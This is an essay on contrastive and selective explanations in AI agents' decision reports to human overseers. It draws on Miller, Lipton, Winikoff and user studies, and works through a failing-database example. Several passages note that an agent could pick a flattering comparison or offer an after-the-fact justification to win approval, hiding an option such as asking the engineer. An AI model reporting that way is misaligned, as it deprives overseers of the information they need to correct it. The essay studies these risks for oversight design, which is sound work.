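# Contrastive and Selective Explanation in AI Decision Reports

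## Contrastive and selective explanation, and the overseer it is meant to help

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened rather than another. A selective explanation names only a few of an event's many causes. Most everyday explanations are both. A passenger who asks why the train was late wants to know why it did not arrive at the scheduled time, and will accept "a signal failed" as an answer, even though the train also had to set out in order to be late. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this habit for decades, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted it as a model for programs that must explain their decisions to people.

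AI agents pursue a task by choosing and carrying out actions. The overseer is the person who approves, corrects or stops them. A decision report is the agent's account of what it chose, or proposes to choose, and why. A contrastive and selective report would be short and would resemble the way colleagues explain things to each other, but if it compares the choice with only one alternative, the overseer may remain unaware of others.

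### An overseer who knows less than the agent

Oversight is hard here because the overseer has less time than the agent and knows less about the task, so they can't redo its work. Before an agent refers a decision to a human, it may have compared dozens of plans against thousands of lines of logs, which nobody can absorb while a system is failing. The report has to omit most of this material, and the agent decides what to omit.

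Some researchers design agents that hand over decisions they are unsure of. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can call on a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent ranks a large set of models of the world by their probability given its experience, and considers only the top ones that together cover a fixed share of its belief, say 95 percent. It then picks the course of action with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Before acting, it also samples one model of the world and one of the mentor's behaviour, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action instead. Cohen and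 Hutter proved that the agent's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of consulting the mentor falls towards zero. They also proved, given an assumption about the agent's models, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. However, the agent is intractable, because in the general case nobody can compute what it should believe. They also warned that in schemes where a mentor watches the agent and steps in when needed, the mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor would never have caused that failure when acting alone.

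In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor takes over the decision completely, so the agent has nothing to explain. But when an agent proposes an action and waits for approval, its overseer is in the position the warning describes. The overseer must judge a plan they did not make and perhaps could not have made, and the decision report may be the only evidence they have time to read.

### Fact and foil

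The vocabulary for such reports comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is the event that happened and Q, the foil, is the alternative that did not. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopted these terms and illustrated them with the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker might want to know why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she rather than Michael opened it. Each foil calls for a different answer. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was an equally good reason to do that.

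People usually leave the foil unstated, and listeners sometimes infer the wrong one. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, open with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and supposedly replied, "because that's where the money is". His reply is correct but assumes the wrong foil. It explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, whereas the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all. The story is probably untrue. Sutton denied the remark and, according to Snopes, credited it to "some enterprising reporter"; O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, traced the saying in print back to 1951.

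Changing the foil can change the correct explanation, even when everyone agrees about what happened. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant attributes to drought and a World Health Organization official attributes to the government's failure to store food. Both are right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought. Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between fact and foil, often a cause of the fact that has no counterpart on the foil's side. In another of his examples, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not also invite him. Lewis's wish to be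 among good friends does not explain that contrast, since he had good friends in both places.

This makes contrastive explanations easy to give. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why the program labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. A full explanation of why the animal counts as a spider would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. Lipton argued that the bare question "why P?", read as "why P rather than not-P?", is often too vague to answer, because an event can fail to happen in so many ways. A specific foil removes much of that vagueness and holds fixed whatever the fact and foil have in common, including features the asker does not know about.

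The brevity of a contrastive explanation also helps someone who has to correct a fault. Lipton imagined a car belching black smoke, whose owner receives a complete scientific account of why the smoke must occur. The account may be of little help, since many causes of the smoke also make the engine run, and removing one of them might simply stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead to the faulty part. An overseer deciding whether to step in has a similar need. But a comparison between two plans will not reveal a defect they share, because it covers only their differences. The car's owner does not face this problem, since the owner knows what normal running is and can name the right foil unaided, whereas an overseer may not know what a better plan would have looked like.

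Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber do not think all explanation is contrastive. They distinguish three kinds of contrast: between properties of one object, between two objects, and between one object at two times. But they hold that some why-questions have no hidden foil. People ask those out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and the right answer traces an unbroken causal chain. Contrastive questions typically come up when something unexpected has happened. Contrastive explanation is therefore enough for most oversight, since an overseer tends to ask for reasons when an agent's choice surprises them. In a routine audit where nothing looks odd, the overseer may instead want the whole chain of events.

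### Counterfactuals and justifications

The terms "counterfactual" and "contrastive" often appear together and are easy to confuse. In theories of causation, the counterfactual is an imagined case in which the cause is missing. For example, the heat caused Elizabeth to open the door if she would have left it shut in a cool room. The foil is an imagined alternative to the outcome. Miller separates the two terms because some authors call the foil a counterfactual too. In work on AI, a counterfactual explanation describes which change in the inputs would have changed the decision, as when a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan.

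A contrastive explanation can tell an overseer what separates two labels without telling them what the program would do if the input were slightly different. In Miller's table of arthropods, a spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, and a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings. "Eight legs" is therefore a good reason for the label "spider" rather than "beetle". But the program would not necessarily have answered "beetle" if two legs had been missing from the picture, because an animal with six legs, eight eyes and no wings matches nothing in the table.

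The difference between explanation and justification matters more for oversight. Miller, following the AI researchers Biran and Cotton, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. An agent could choose a plan because its training rewarded quick results, and then defend the plan by its low price. Even if the price were correct and the defence sound, the overseer would learn nothing about how the agent will choose when the quick plan is expensive. Researchers use "faithfulness" for the degree to which the stated reasons are those that produced the decision. A contrastive sentence such as "this plan is cheaper than that one" can be either an explanation or a justification, and an overseer can't tell which from its wording.

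Miller notes that people explain things to persuade as well as to inform, and that a designer who wants users to trust a system may care more about convincing them than about conveying the true cause. He writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation might even be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. That may be defensible in a program that encourages people to exercise. But an overseer's job includes refusing, so choosing an explanation because it is convincing rather than likely defeats the purpose of the overseer asking for one.

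### What Miller's survey found

Much of the case for contrastive and selective reports rests on Miller's survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller did the survey because he thought that AI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He argued that the experts who build a system are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson understand it. He drew four findings from the survey.

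The first finding is that explanations are contrastive, in the sense already described. The second is that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. Miller adds that cognitive biases influence the choice, so the finding describes what people do and doesn't guarantee that they pick well.

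Thirdly, citing probabilities seldom improves an explanation. Miller accepts that truth and likelihood matter, but argues that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it, and that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for the person who asked. This finding applies less well to oversight than the others do, because someone who must approve a risky step needs to know how likely it is to fail, even if that number does not make the explanation more satisfying.

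The last finding is that explanations are social. People use them to pass on knowledge in conversation, and tailor them to what they think the listener already believes. An agent that explained itself this way would need some idea of what its overseer knows. If that idea is wrong, the agent may leave out something that it assumes is obvious but that the overseer had not thought of.

The survey is good evidence of how people explain and which explanations they like to receive. Miller also argues, plausibly, that laypeople will find a machine's contrastive explanations more intuitive and valuable. Neither point shows that overseers who receive such explanations approve more good decisions and stop more bad ones. Only experiments that count people's correct and mistaken decisions can settle that. The survey also gives some reason for caution, because Miller reports that people find explanations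 with fewer causes more believable. If brevity raises belief whether or not the decision was sound, a short report could make an overseer more confident without making them any better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

### A failing database

In an invented example of this difficulty, the database behind an online shop begins to fail at night, and an AI agent has to deal with it. The agent can choose from four actions, which form its option set. The costs are in thousands of dollars and are assumed to be correct.

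| Option | Action | Cost | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Switch to the standby copy of the database | 30 | – |
| B | Restore last night's backup | 400 | A saves 370 |
| C | Repair the database in place | 60 | A saves 30 |
| D | Pause orders and ask the engineer on call | 20 | A costs 10 more |

The agent chose A, so A is the fact, and any of the other three can serve as the foil. A report that explains "A rather than B" shows a saving of 370, while one that explains "A rather than D" shows a loss of 10. Both are true, but an overseer who reads only the first will probably think that the agent did well. They can check the two prices and the subtraction, find no mistake, and still not know that a cheaper option was available. D may be called a serious alternative, an available option that the overseer might reasonably have preferred had they known of it.

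The comparison with C would not have helped either. A, B and C differ in price and method, but in all three the agent fixes the problem by itself. Only D involves a human. Any comparison among the first three therefore holds that shared feature fixed, as Lipton described, and the question of whether the agent should have asked for help never comes up.

The saving of 370 could be the agent's real reason for choosing A over B, though it could equally be a justification the agent added afterwards. Cost cannot be the reason it chose A over D, since D is cheaper, so something else must have decided the choice. Perhaps the agent never considered D, gave weight to keeping the shop open, or had learned in training to finish tasks without calling anyone. These possibilities call for very different responses from the overseer, but a report that compares A only with B gives the overseer no reason to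 ask which one is true.

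## Choosing the alternative against which a decision is explained

In the database example, the choice of foil determines whether the overseer hears about option D, pausing orders and asking the engineer on call. The agent or the overseer could choose the foil, as could a model that predicts what the overseer expected or a third party such as an auditor. A designer could also set a fixed rule in advance, such as requiring every report to compare the chosen action with asking a human.

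### Leaving the choice to the agent

The agent is the obvious candidate to choose the alternative, because it weighed the options and can identify which came closest to winning. It can also choose immediately, without taking up anyone's time. If it chose A over B and C and reports honestly, it will probably compare A with C, the closer competitor on price.

If the agent chooses the foil, it also sets the test by which the overseer judges it. An agent that has learned to seek approval has a reason to pick B, the more flattering foil. Even an honest agent can't compare A with D if it never thought of D.

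### Predicting what the overseer expected

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) describes the foil behind a why-question as a "window" into the questioner's mental model, because it shows what they expected to happen. An agent that could guess this foil could answer the overseer's question before they asked it.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people guess which alternative a questioner has in mind. They wrote five short scenarios with three variants each, making 15 vignettes, and recruited 200 people in the United States. In one vignette, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better than an open window, but Sally opens the window. About 50 people read that someone had asked why she did this, and chose which of three options the questioner meant. Three other groups of about 50 read the same vignettes. One group, which did not know what Sally had done, said what could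 happen next. Another said which alternative was most similar to what she did, and the last said what could have happened instead.

Each vignette had three options, which gave 45 percentages to compare. The share of people who picked an option as the foil correlated .58 with the share who had expected it beforehand, .62 with the share who found it most similar, and .82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation. Prior and hindsight expectations correlated at .86, so the linear analysis alone separates them poorly. But when the researchers modelled individual choices instead of percentages, prior expectation predicted them worse than a uniform guess, while hindsight expectation predicted them much better.

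This is probably because readers learn something from the event itself. Before Sally acts, Frank seems the person most likely to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, readers infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour, and they naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. An agent that wants to anticipate its overseer should therefore estimate what the overseer will think possible after learning of its choice. An overseer who had expected a restore from backup might learn from the report that a standby copy existed, and then wonder why the agent was in too much of a hurry to call the engineer first.

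Language models vary in how often they choose the same foil as people. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four models and collected 50 answers per vignette in each condition. The most frequent answer matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B and in 10 for GPT-5.2. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched it in 6 and 5, about what random choice among three options would produce. No model's expectation judgments predicted its own foil choices better than a uniform guess. Newer models may do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg advise people to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

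The experiment was also easier than oversight in one important respect, because participants had to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. An agent usually knows more than its overseer, so it has to model what the overseer doesn't know as well as what they expect. Predicted foils are most useful when the overseer's expectation is mistaken and the report can correct it. Besch and Gerstenberg cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's own decisions. But if the overseer has never thought of D, even a perfect prediction of their foil will leave D out.

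### Contrasts between properties, objects and times

So far every foil has been another action the agent could have taken that night. Van Bouwel and Weber's three kinds of contrast allow other foils. The question "Why did the agent switch to the standby copy rather than repair the database?" contrasts two properties. To contrast objects, the overseer might ask why the agent switched the shop's database to its standby copy but repaired the payroll database in place. To contrast times, they might ask why the agent switched that night but paused orders and called the engineer during a similar failure in March.

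These differences affect what an overseer can check. The repair in the property contrast never took place, so its price of 60 is only an estimate, and probably the agent's own. In the other two contrasts, both events happened, and the overseer can check them against the logs. The comparison with March would also reveal D without the agent's help, but only because someone had used D before. Besch and Gerstenberg also mention norm contrasts, in which the foil is what normally happens or ought to happen. A company's written procedure for outages could supply that foil, if one exists and fits the case.

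### Letting the overseer name the foil

An overseer who names the foil gets an answer to the question they have, and the agent can't steer them towards a flattering comparison. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for automated planners, programs that take a list of possible actions, a starting state and a goal, and return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first collected the questions that people ask about such plans. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about plans in three settings, and 151 were contrastive. In 75 questions, the most common type, participants asked why the plan used a certain action rather than leaving it out. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than a specific other one, and most of the rest concerned actions missing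 from the plan or the timing and order of actions.

Their system answers a user's question by planning again. In their running example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets around a warehouse. A user who doesn't see why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5 selects that question, and the software turns the foil into a constraint that Jerry must not make that trip. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem and runs the same planner again. Any plan it finds solves the original problem without that trip. The interface shows the old and new plans side by side, with their costs, and colours the actions that were added, dropped or rescheduled. The user learns what the disputed trip was for if the new plan is worse, or finds a flaw in the original if the new plan is better, which can happen because planners often return a plan that is not the best possible. The user can then add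 more constraints, or go back and try a different one.

Replanning is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about problems from planning competitions. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time, and the worst case added 117 seconds. On two of the space-station crew scheduling problems, the planner found no plan within the three-minute limit when answering the question meant forbidding an action.

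The most common type of question in the study also eases the concern that overseers can't name good alternatives, because they don't need to have one in mind. To ask why the agent used A rather than not using it, the overseer only has to forbid the switch, and the planner must then find the best plan without it. In the database example, the reply might be C at a price of 60, which would reassure the overseer. A more specific constraint, that a human must confirm any change to the database, would lead the planner to D.

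That works only if "ask the engineer" is among the actions in the planner's model. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, including the names of all actions and objects, so an overseer cannot express a foil that the planner's model lacks. An agent built on a language model can take the question in plain English, but it often has no formal list of actions to search. When it offers a plan without A, therefore, nothing guarantees that the plan would work or that no better one exists.

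### Evaluative AI

Miller later came to think that letting people question a recommendation was not enough. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks contrastive explanation resembles Bluster, and calls it "persuasive" because it gives only evidence for the recommended option and against the others. It also compares each option only with the recommended one, so in the database example a report recommending A would never compare C with D.

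Miller proposes "evaluative AI" instead, in which the program need not recommend anything. The person picks a hypothesis, and the program lists the evidence for and against it, whether it rates the hypothesis as likely or unlikely. His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The program highlights the three most likely, and the doctor opens one of them, basal cell carcinoma. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

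*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable user study. It asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, given six features such as age and location. For each feature, a model calculated the evidence for a price class as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of seeing that feature if the house was in the class divided by the probability of seeing it if the house was not. A positive value supports the class and a negative one counts against it. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it, another saw that evidence without the prediction, and the third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

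| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The error score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Evidence on all three prices produced the best score and took no longer to use. It greatly reduced overreliance compared with showing the prediction, though participants disagreed with the model somewhat more when it was right. But the evidence came from the same fallible model. In a follow-up, 95 new participants explained their answers. The evidence for one house pointed firmly to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw the evidence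 for all three prices chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He had 375 people in Germany estimate how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. In the evaluative group, participants had to click to see the evidence for and against. That group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without any help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, though the five groups did not differ significantly. The scores are noisy because each person made only four estimates. The record of clicks is more informative, and it shows that only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. People in this group also mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when describing how they had decided, 1.6 on average against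 3.1 among people without help, which suggests that they left part of the thinking to the program.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people need before they say yes. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without simulated help that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without help, and the shift was largest when an explanation was added. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without help but were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. People without help were very cautious and missed many real themes, so the lower standard is not wrong in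 itself. Still, the form of the advice, and not only its content, affected how readily people said yes.

Another group in that experiment saw a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations, and their standard of evidence fell too. An agent that asks for approval of A has already made its recommendation, so attaching a list of alternatives to the request resembles this design more than Prudence. To get the benefit that Miller hopes for, the agent would have to show the overseer the options first and withhold its own choice until the overseer had looked at them. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. The stakes are high enough in the case of the failing database, but the overseer may not have time to explore.

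### Options the overseer cannot think of

All these studies gave participants the options. Participants chose among three prices, judged whether an income was above or below a threshold, or said whether a theme was present, so none of them had to think of an alternative that wasn't on the screen. The studies therefore do not test the main objection to user-named foils, which is that overseers can name only the alternatives they can think of, and here they know less about the task than the agent does.

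Research on how people generate options gives the objection some support. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a study by Srinivasan and colleagues in which people facing open-ended decisions first thought of options that were similar to one another and mostly good, then of options that were more varied and worse. Searching this way is efficient in everyday life, but an overseer who starts from the agent's proposal may think of other technical repairs and stop before reaching a different kind of option, such as closing the shop for an hour.

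Testing the proposed option harder does not always make up for having fewer options to compare it with. Miller reports a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. But a wrong diagnosis leaves contrary evidence in the patient, and a second-best plan may leave none. The overseer could test the switch to the standby copy thoroughly and find that it works exactly as promised. Its only fault is that D was cheaper, which no test of A alone will show.

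Miller accepts that the program may have to help with options as well as evidence. It could show likely options without ranking them, or wait for the person to choose and then flag any strong disagreement. Later proposals divide the work more evenly between the person and the program. In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), both can put forward hypotheses, and the program updates its support as the person's ideas change. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking the hypotheses using a network of arguments that support or attack one another. A user who disagrees could change the weight of an argument or add a hypothesis.

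These proposals extend the overseer's list, but they also give the program back some control over what is on it. This does little harm in the skin-cancer example, because the seven diagnoses are fixed and a doctor who sees three highlighted knows which four the program considered unlikely. The overseer of the database agent has no fixed list to check against, so if the agent suggests A, B and C, nothing on the screen shows that D is missing.

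### Third parties and fixed rules

A third party could fill that gap if it knew the situation but had no stake in the agent's approval. Yin and colleagues imagine several AI agents, each contributing the arguments about a different medical treatment according to its expertise. In the database example, a second agent could look at the logs before seeing the first agent's report and draw up its own options. It would need nearly the same access and skill as the first, and two agents with the same training might overlook the same things. A human expert would be more independent, but the natural expert here is the engineer on call, and consulting the engineer is already most of option D.

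A fixed rule takes less work, and its main advantage is that someone chooses it before the decision arises, when nobody knows which comparison will make the agent look good. Formal systems already use such rules when a question doesn't state its foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) defines how to derive the foil from the network of arguments. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It combines the reasons against every valid foil, roughly every action the agent could have taken instead at the same choice point. Those foils would include D if the agent's program contained it, but for an agent with dozens of plans the report would soon become too long to read.

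Comparing the choice with the runner-up keeps the report short and usually gives an informative contrast, because the two options were close. However, the runner-up comes from the agent's own ranking, so if the agent never considered D, its runner-up may well be C. The runner-up can also be nearly identical to the choice, such as the same switch ten minutes later, and then the overseer learns almost nothing from the comparison.

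Doing nothing is always an alternative, and the agent can't leave it out by failing to think of it. Comparing the decision with doing nothing is useful when the agent should not have acted, for instance because the failure would have cleared up by itself. But while a shop's database is going down, nearly any repair is better than none, so even B at 400 might look sensible.

Requiring the agent to always compare its choice with asking a human would have revealed D, and the overseer could have asked what the extra 10 spent on A achieved. But asking a human will usually be slower and no better, and overseers who read that in every report may stop reading it. The rule also works here only because the missing option happened to involve a person. If the agent had overlooked a cheaper automatic repair, the report would have followed the rule and the overseer still would not have known about the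 repair.

An overseer can combine the rule with questions of their own. The report would first compare the chosen action with asking a human. The overseer could then forbid that action, or some feature of it, and see what the agent proposes instead. This covers one gap that designers can foresee, as well as whatever makes the overseer suspicious. It doesn't cover options that neither the agent nor the overseer has thought of. To find those, they would need someone else to look at the problem afresh.

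## Working out the reasons that separate the two options

Once someone has chosen a foil, the agent has to find the reasons that favoured the fact over it. Philosophers have proposed tests for what counts as such a reason, and AI researchers have turned these tests into procedures a program can run. The procedures depend on a record of what the agent could have done, and agents built on language models rarely keep one.

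### The Difference Condition

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* summarises an early test that Hesslow proposed in the 1980s. The test compares an object that has some property with similar objects that lack it. A cause explains the difference if it would have given the other objects the property too and the first object would have lacked the property without it. In Hesslow's example, a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The cigarette passes the test because it would have set other barns alight and this barn would have survived without it. Oxygen fails because other barns contain it and do not burn.

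Lipton's later test, the Difference Condition, requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's case. He modelled it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter finds a cause by comparing two cases that are otherwise alike. In Lipton's example, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but only if Jones never had syphilis. David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, that the explanation must be something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil. Lipton objected that Smith's syphilis meets this rule even if both men were infected, because Smith's infection would not have caused Jones's paresis.

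An agent could exploit Lewis's looser rule. It might explain that it switched to the standby copy rather than restoring the backup because the standby copy had passed its last test. This explanation satisfies Lewis's rule even if the backup had also passed its test, because the standby copy's result was a cause of the switch and would not have been a cause of the restore. Under the Difference Condition, the overseer can reject the explanation after checking that the backup also passed.

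Lipton admitted that his account was incomplete. He had no general rule for which absences count as explanations. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that does not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle and Botterill, 2013) proposes a small amendment to the Difference Condition to solve this. Lipton also left open what to cite when there are several differences and some favour the foil, as happens in most decisions with a trade-off.

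The condition also works smoothly only when both cases happened, as they did with Smith and Jones. The agent chose between switching and restoring only once, so nobody can inspect the events of a night on which it restored the backup. To explain the contrast, the agent needs a way to work out what that night would have been like.

### A structural model of contrast

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations showing how each variable depends on others. Fixing a variable at a new value and recalculating the rest shows what would have happened. Miller builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of a cause as a set of values that actually held and without which the event would not have occurred, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. The set must contain no value that could be left out.

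A contrastive cause is a pair of sets of values for the same variables. The first set contains actual values that helped to cause the fact. The second contains values that would have helped to cause the foil in some hypothetical case that the model allows. The foil must not have happened, each variable must have a different value in the two sets, and the sets must be as large as these conditions permit.

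Two rows of Miller's arthropod table are enough to show how this works.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "bee" and someone asks why it did not choose "fly". All five features helped cause the label, because changing any one gives a combination that no longer matches a bee. But bees and flies have the same legs and eyes, so those features don't explain why the label was "bee" rather than "fly". The contrastive cause pairs the bee's stinger and four wings with the fly's two wings and lack of a stinger. A program with data only on the number of wings could still give a correct partial answer.

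Miller also proved that the foil would occur if all the differences together took the foil's values, which connects his definition to Hesslow's. Here, taking away the stinger and two of the wings produces a fly. The theorem does not cover a difference cited alone, such as the spider's eight legs.

The definition applies only to foils that are possible in the model. If an overseer asks why the agent did not call the engineer, and the agent cannot call anyone, no contrastive cause exists. Miller thinks the right answer here is that the foil was not feasible. That answer would be useful to the overseer, who could then give the agent a way to call for help.

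The definition is simpler for contrasts between two events that both happened, because the values on each side come from the record rather than a hypothetical case. The two events can even involve different versions of a program. An overseer could ask why the agent called the engineer in March but fixed the fault alone after an update, and the reason might be the update rather than the fault.

### From a goal tree to a list of reasons

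Few agents come with the equations that a structural model needs, so someone has to write them. Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* starts instead from what a BDI agent already has, a tree of goals and plans for reaching them, written by a programmer. Each goal branches into subgoals or actions. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch, and others require it to choose one, with conditions that determine which branches are available.

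In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can also get decent free coffee from its colleague Ann's office if she is there, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. In the kitchen plan, the agent fetches a card, either its own or a colleague's, then walks to the kitchen and gets the coffee.

To explain an action in full, the algorithm collects three kinds of reason:

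- Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
- Beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible, such as having a card, and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options. The algorithm omits conditions that the agent's own earlier steps brought about, such as being at the shop before paying there.
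- Valuings are preferences for the chosen option over others that were available.

The reasons the algorithm lists depend on the type of choice. For example, if the agent must try options in a fixed order, it lists only the failed conditions of earlier options, and no preferences.

Suppose the agent fetched its own card and got coffee from the kitchen. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, but only two remain if the question adds "instead of a colleague's card".

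| Reason | Kind | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The algorithm shortens the list by removing the reasons that the fact and foil share. Wanting kitchen coffee and the availability of a staff card are equally good reasons to borrow a colleague's card, so it removes both. It also removes Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, because they belong to the earlier choice of where to get coffee, which is the same whichever card the agent fetched. It keeps the reasons attached to the choice where the fact and foil diverge, and to any choices below it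 on the path to the fact.

The two remaining reasons are true and answer the question, but the explanation no longer mentions shop coffee, a third option that was available and better. An overseer who would have been happy to pay for good coffee could read the short answer, find nothing wrong with it and never learn that the agent could have bought some.

The filter can also remove the most important reason. In another of Winikoff's scenarios, a search-and-rescue drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation uses charging the battery as the foil, and the only reason left is that the drone was not yet at the station. The filter removes the low battery, presumably because it is an equally good reason to charge. This explanation would not help someone who wondered why the drone had left the search.

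Winikoff also drops the conditions for steps that came before the one in question. He argues that people ask about the first action they did not expect, so they must have found the earlier steps unobjectionable. This is a reasonable inference when the questioner understands the task, but an overseer who knows less than the agent may have failed to recognise a mistake in an earlier step. If the agent reports without being asked, it has no question from which to infer what the overseer found unexpected.

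### Valid foils and the shape of the tree

When a question names no foil, the algorithm has to find the possible ones. Winikoff counts an action as a valid foil if the agent did not do it and if it and the fact lie on different branches of a shared choice. Both actions must also be possible first steps on their branches. If the fact is that the agent fetched its own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Paying at the shop does not qualify, because the agent would have to walk there first.

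The algorithm combines the reasons against all of these foils, so it drops a reason only if that reason is irrelevant to every foil. In the coffee example it drops none, because the kitchen and shop plans split at the top of the tree, and explaining why the agent fetched its card rather than walking to the shop takes all six reasons. The agent can give the two-reason answer only when someone has chosen the colleague's card as the foil.

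How much a contrastive explanation leaves out therefore depends on how the programmer arranged the tree. In the database example, all four options could sit directly under the goal of dealing with the failure. Asked about "A rather than B", the algorithm would then go to that shared choice and list the agent's preference for A over every other available option there, including D (pausing orders and asking the engineer). But a programmer might well group A, B and C under a subgoal called "repair automatically" and put D on a separate branch. For the same question, the algorithm would then consider only the choice among the three automatic repairs, and the answer would omit D.

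Both trees describe the same options, and the agent makes the same decision with either. An overseer who sees only the explanation can't tell which tree produced it. Even the first tree would show only that the agent preferred A to D. However, Winikoff notes that programmers can extend the tree with each option's effects on the agent's values, which would let the agent explain the preference.

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, and each goal had two to five branches. He based these numbers on a published tree with 22 nodes. For every action in every tree, he compared the length of the full explanation with the length of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. Once the full explanation exceeded about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing. Contrastive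 explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

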